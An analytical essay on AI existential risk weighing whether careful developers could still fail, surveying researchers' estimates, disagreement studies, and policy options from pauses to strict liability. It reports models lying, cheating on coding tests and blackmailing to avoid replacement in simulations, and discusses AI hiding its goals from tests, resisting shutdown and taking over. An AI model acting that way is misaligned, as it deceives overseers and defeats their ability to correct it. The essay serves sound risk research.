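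Most of the evidence also comes from the organisations whose conduct is in question. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was running its own review, with external advisors and under its own Safety and Security Committee, while other industry executives demanded more detail. A developer has some reason to prefer an operational explanation, because it can promise to fix a configuration, whereas a fault in the model's reasoning casts doubt on the product. Anthropic's September assessment went against that interest. However, Anthropic's first search had missed one of the four incidents, which came to light only because staff were gathering transcripts to give to METR. Outside access, which several proposals would make compulsory, can evidently reveal incidents that an internal search misses.

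Paté-Cornell could estimate how a design error would affect an oil platform because engineers understand fairly well how steel behaves under load. In her formula, incidents like those of 2026 help estimate P(e), how often organisations make mistakes with AI. For systems far more capable than Mythos 5, nobody has comparable knowledge of P(failure | e), the probability of failure given a mistake. Without it, even a complete record of mistakes would not give a probability of catastrophe.

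## Who expects failure even with careful work, and what do they propose?

No one can test a superintelligence yet, so anyone judging whether careful developers could control one has to rely partly on argument. A few prominent researchers are nearly sure that they could not. Others think the problem needs more time than competition between developers allows, or that current methods are working better than expected. Some people expect a catastrophe even if every AI system does what its developer wants.

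### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known writers who think residual risk is very high. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing their goals. In the second, a superintelligence must never try to kill us, because it would succeed. The book compares the transition to a rocket launch, where engineers can run as many simulations and ground tests as they like but can adjust very little after lift-off.

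Careful work mostly means testing systems, finding faults and fixing them. If the most important fault appears only once a system is strong enough to overpower humans, a careful company may miss it just as a careless one would. Writing for MIRI in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods. They expect AI to pass human ability quickly, as it did in Go, where within a year it went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

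An alignment researcher who debated the book online doubted that there would be a single moment of takeoff. Companies release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more responsibility. The researcher argued that if these models were becoming more inclined to act covertly, people would see the harm grow from one generation to the next, well before any system could cause extinction. The researcher found it implausible that a method could work one day and fail completely after one more short training run, as happens in the book's fictional scenario.

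Another participant gave an example of how the warnings could stop. In it, misaligned systems above some level of capability, X, can reliably hide their goals, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study misaligned systems only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Systems that cannot hide their goals may also differ in important ways from those that can. The participant called this example relatively pessimistic, though not totally implausible.

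The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. The researcher who expected visible warnings also thought that current alignment methods would not scale, and did not expect success by default. But if that researcher is right about the warnings, extinction would come only after a series of growing disasters that people had failed to act on or had been unable to fix. Much of the risk could then be institutional, though more of it is residual if the warnings stop at X.

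Even Soares has written that he is fairly pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the most central technical problems. His R is therefore very high for a well-run company using today's methods, but could be much lower if the world spent decades on the right research.

### Why a few months may not be enough

Kokotajlo also expects the current race to end badly, but he thinks careful people could probably solve alignment in about a decade, so he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. His co-author Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

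In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave several reasons why a delay of a few months would not be enough. Misaligned systems may conceal their faults until it is too late, so developers can't simply release a model and fix whatever goes wrong. Developers may also change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could force them to stop and repeat a training run. Part of the alignment tax may also be extra development time.

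He doubted that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. The low remaining risk under Plan A therefore depends on getting its first AI researchers right, so that a billion of them can then work at a hundred times human speed.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) puts similar hopes in automated researchers, and one reader's comment on the essay explains what could go wrong. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Five independent reviewers who each miss a flaw one time in five would all miss it only about once in 3,000 times, but five copies of one model might all miss it one time in five. The commenter added that checking only the difficult judgements wouldn't solve this, because research involves small judgements at every stage,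 from structuring the code to choosing which results to plot.

Plan A has AIs from different companies monitor one another. This helps only to the extent that the companies' models make different mistakes, which is hard to establish if the companies trained them on similar data with similar methods.

An optimistic objection to Kokotajlo's view is that people might survive without doing the work well. One forum essay argues that systems of roughly human ability may be easy to align, and that most successful human ventures look messy up close. The essay claims only that humanity has more than a 10% chance of avoiding takeover even with very little effort, which someone who thinks disaster more likely than not could accept.

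### Evidence that alignment is tractable

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. In early 2025, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on tests of their code and blackmailing people in simulations to avoid being replaced. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well.

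Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI tries to lead a model into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and another AI grades the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple changes to training reduced one fault, agentic misalignment, to essentially zero. Leike considers these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

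He does not think the same methods will align a superintelligence. People can still read and understand what current models do, which he calls working "on easy mode". He wants to build a model that is as good as humans at alignment research and that people have reason to trust, then have it work on the harder problem. Such a model is easier to supervise because its supervisors know alignment research better than any other subject. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes more capable models as better aligned, but says the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes.

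The incidents of summer 2026, several months after Leike's essay, showed that removing one kind of misbehaviour from the tests had not removed the others. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, if real, fits Leike's claim that developers can correct visible faults, but it can't show whether they would correct hidden ones.

His colleague Evan Hubinger worries most about hidden faults. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. He uses the researcher Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If alignment means only training away faults that people can easily detect, Hubinger considers it a steam-engine problem and expects developers to succeed. But he thinks alignment as a whole could well be as hard as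 Apollo, because models have not yet reached the stage where he expects the hard parts to appear.

One hard part is supervising a system whose work is too complex for people to check, and another is telling whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch, often because their intentions appeared in their written reasoning. Hubinger expects this to change as models get stronger. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a superintelligence, so when it misbehaves it tends to copy the villainous AIs of fiction. A stronger model could imitate what it predicts a real superintelligence would do, which might include hiding its goals.

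In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would be a catastrophic problem.

| Source of misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic problem |
|---|---|
| Training on text alone | 5–10% |
| Further training that accidentally favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% |
| Extensive training on long tasks in the world, such as running a company | 20–25% |

By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the first range to 1–5%. He still considered the third source the most worrying and thought developers had barely encountered it. If the three are independent, the 2024 figures imply a 32–43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. But he didn't say how much effort he was assuming, so the figures can't be read as residual risk. He warned that even automated researchers might need more time than a race would allow.

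Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes much closer than Leike or Hubinger to saying that the companies' conduct is the main danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He gives no probability, but his position is close to Ben's view, in which R is low and most of the danger is excess.

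### Catastrophe with obedient systems

All these positions concern systems that don't do what their developers intend. The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects much of the danger to come later, from interactions among many AI systems. In an online discussion, he gave about a 50% chance that such interactions would cause human extinction some years after developers have individually "safe" systems running. Another participant took his overall estimate to be about 80%, and he did not dispute it.

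His wording suggests that the 50% is part of the 80% total, so interactions among safe systems account for 50 points and everything else for 30. But he might have meant a 50% chance of extinction if developers first succeed in building safe systems. The chance of an earlier extinction would then have to be 60%, and the later danger would add only 20 points (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8).

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, offers a more general argument, with no probabilities. It makes three claims:

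- Alignment has no fixed target. People disagree about values and change their minds, and widespread use of AI may itself change what they want.
- Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. For sufficiently general systems, no procedure can always determine whether they satisfy an alignment property on every possible input.
- Aligned systems may still cause harm together. In one experiment that Großmann cites, groups of AI agents trained to follow Anthropic's ethical principles achieved business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics.

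The second claim is about guarantees, while R is a probability. A property may hold nearly all the time even if nobody can prove it in every case. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. This matters for existential risk only if a single failure can spread or do irreversible damage. Großmann suggests that this could happen, for example if a faulty system copies itself, but does not estimate how often.

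The third claim is harder to answer with better engineering. A company could build exactly the system it wanted and still contribute to a disaster that no company intended, much as the railways did in 1914. Großmann admits that none of the cited experiments first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. One could object that alignment research is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann responds that nobody can reliably predict which effects will grow into catastrophes in a complex society. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't by itself justify a high probability of catastrophe.

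The danger Critch describes is residual risk if careful effort means good work by each developer, but much of it becomes excess risk if careful effort includes worldwide rules on how AI systems are built and used. Critch's best guess at a solution was a global system of rules for the use of computing power, though he said the guess was not an optimistic one. The other participant thought that safe AI systems might work out how to cooperate if people asked them to, but only if the systems were good at such problems, which are partly philosophical.

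### Does blaming the companies hide the difficulty?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's view, which he calls the "operational excellence theory of alignment", on the grounds that people who hear mostly about reckless companies may conclude that a better company would succeed. He agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by working badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he says Amodei asserts without argument that good work and moderate caution will also be enough for far more capable systems.

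The objection matters because Anthropic's strategy depends on its safety practices being good enough once everyone adopts them. Amodei wants the company to stay at the front of the field so that others copy those practices, a process he calls a "race to the top". He admits that leading also speeds up the field, which may be justified if the practices would work. Mowshowitz thinks they would not, so in his view the company is accelerating a dangerous technology in return for safety measures that will fail. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the company looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods.

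*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a September 2026 exchange in which Jacob Coxon mostly criticized AI companies' conduct and Hubinger mostly stressed the difficulty of the problem. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

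People who stress how companies behave can reply that companies decide how much effort the problem gets, including how many people work on safety, how long they have, and whether to hold back a model that no one understands. Greenblatt, quoted by Transformer, says risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Amodei similarly says that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

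This reply is convincing if good conduct includes waiting as long as the problem requires, but much weaker if good conduct means testing thoroughly on roughly the present schedule. Amodei has moved some way towards the first meaning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

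Stressing the difficulty of alignment can also mislead people, if it implies that an easy problem would be safe. Hubinger thinks developers are capable of solving alignment if it is only as hard as building the steam engine. A critic replied that even then developers are not, unless they and governments start to take extinction risk more seriously.

### Studies of why people disagree

Three studies have looked for the source of such disagreements, though none asked people to estimate the risk under a stated level of care.

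The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

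The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, many of the sceptics evidently did not think AI would be harmless. They may have disagreed with the concerned group mainly about how soon the danger would arrive and how much time people would have to deal with it.

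Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured beliefs instead of probabilities. Field invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and the 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own and that we could always turn it off. Those in the other saw it as an agent that might resist control.

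Safety researchers gave the statement about turning AI off a mean rating of 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics, but all nine of their mean ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field concludes that explaining these ideas better would help. The correlation doesn't show that ignorance makes people less worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

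Respondents to Field's survey disagree mostly about whether there is a serious control problem at all. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will give a low P and a low R, no matter how companies behave. A respondent who doubts that we could always turn an AI off might be thinking of a system that resists shutdown, or of a company that refuses to shut it down because that would lose money.

The third study, *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), draws on 17 interviews with safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and what people could do about it. Seven respondents accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four emphasised recklessness or a lack of care by the companies building the leading models. These counts are minimums, because not every interview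 covered every topic.

One respondent, Adam Gleave, called it an open question whether "a reasonably careful AI company" would be enough to prevent a takeover. This is close to asking for R, but McLean did not collect other people's answers to it. No one from MIRI was available for an interview, so the study lacks the people most likely to say that care would not be enough.

### A ban, a slowdown or better rules

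Someone who expects even careful developers to fail has good reason to want nobody to build the system yet. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert catastrophe, and MIRI has since called for AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei has offered to slow to about 85 km/h, but even 50 would be too fast because the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

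Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would mean giving up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new leading model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

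Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed its next model by about six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

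Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year, so the voluntary waits would be far too short by his standard, and the legal ones might be too. Either kind could also delay development by less than these totals, because developers could keep working with their previous model during each wait.

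Ada and Ben show how someone might choose between a ban and better rules. Both put the risk at 40% if nothing changes. Suppose a law would make every developer careful, and a ban has a 60% chance of holding. If the ban fails, the race resumes and the risk returns to 40%.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 40% | 40% |
| Law that makes every developer careful | 35% | 5% |
| Ban with a 60% chance of holding | 16% | 16% |

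Ada should prefer the ban and Ben the law. Ada should prefer any ban with more than a 12.5% chance of holding, and Ben only a ban with more than an 87.5% chance, so they could disagree about a ban even if they agreed on how likely it was to hold. These thresholds leave out the benefits of AI that a ban would give up and the possibility that a failed ban would make the race worse.

But both would prefer either policy to nothing, and people with opposed diagnoses support some of the same measures. A verified slowdown gives Ben's careful developers time to use the methods they have and Ada's researchers time to look for new ones. Outside evaluators can expose a company that cuts corners, and may also produce evidence that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve. Mowshowitz rejects Amodei's view of alignment but strongly agrees with him that a federal law should set a minimum standard and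 leave states free to go further.

People also agree that commercial competition does harm but disagree about who should restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but argues that an industry racing for customers and investors should not regulate itself. A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calls for the companies to negotiate a common pace immediately, with independent verification, to supplement legislation because governments may act too slowly.

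These allies would probably disagree once the agreed waiting period ended. If the tests looked good, Ben would want to go ahead, but Ada would want the pause to continue unless the tests could have detected a system that was hiding its goals. A law that sets only the length of the wait would not resolve this.

Nearly everyone supports more research, but the type matters. Leike wants to automate alignment research as soon as possible. Hubinger agrees, but thinks humans must also work on the hard parts themselves, or they won't know what to ask of the automated researchers. He favours interpretability because a more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test without being better at hiding the thought that it is being tested. He also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and practise detecting and correcting them. This kind of work could lower R, while research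 that only helps companies find ordinary faults sooner would mainly reduce excess risk.

Großmann would put more resources into making society resilient. That includes monitoring how AI systems affect institutions after release, holding those who deploy them accountable, and preparing developers and public bodies to respond together when, for example, AI agents overwhelm a system for public comments. These measures don't require solving alignment, but they depend on having time to respond to the harm.

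### Paying for harm that care would not prevent

Negligence law separates excess risk from residual risk, because a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei supports this standard for AI companies, in addition to regulation, and says responsibility should depend on fault. Under this standard, victims would bear the losses from a disaster that happened despite reasonable care.

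Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Suppose a carefully built model would earn its developer $600 million but has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. Under a negligence rule, the developer can ignore that figure and release the model because it was careful, but under strict liability it would lose $400 million on average, so it has reason to wait, find a safer method or abandon the model.

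Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for the second approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for which American courts already impose strict liability. One advantage is that courts would not have to determine what a careful developer would have done, which was difficult even for the well-documented incidents of 2026. Großmann notes that, under negligence law, courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. A company that couldn't interpret a suspicious pattern inside its model might escape liability under that test.

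Amodei's preference is consistent with his view of the risk. If careful developers can make the danger very small, a negligence rule covers nearly all of the risk. The rule would leave one-eighth of the risk uncovered on Ben's numbers and seven-eighths on Ada's. The uncovered part could be larger, because courts usually compare a company's conduct with ordinary good practice and would be unlikely to call a developer negligent for failing to wait ten years.

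Neither rule can make anyone pay for human extinction, since no courts or victims would remain. Even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in cases of lesser harm. If one in 1,000 accidents of a certain kind would be expected to become a trillion-dollar catastrophe, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each accident. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still existed and had money. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but doubts that it can do the job alone, because the incentives are misaligned. Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If dangerous systems behave well until they can win, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, courts may see few such accidents.
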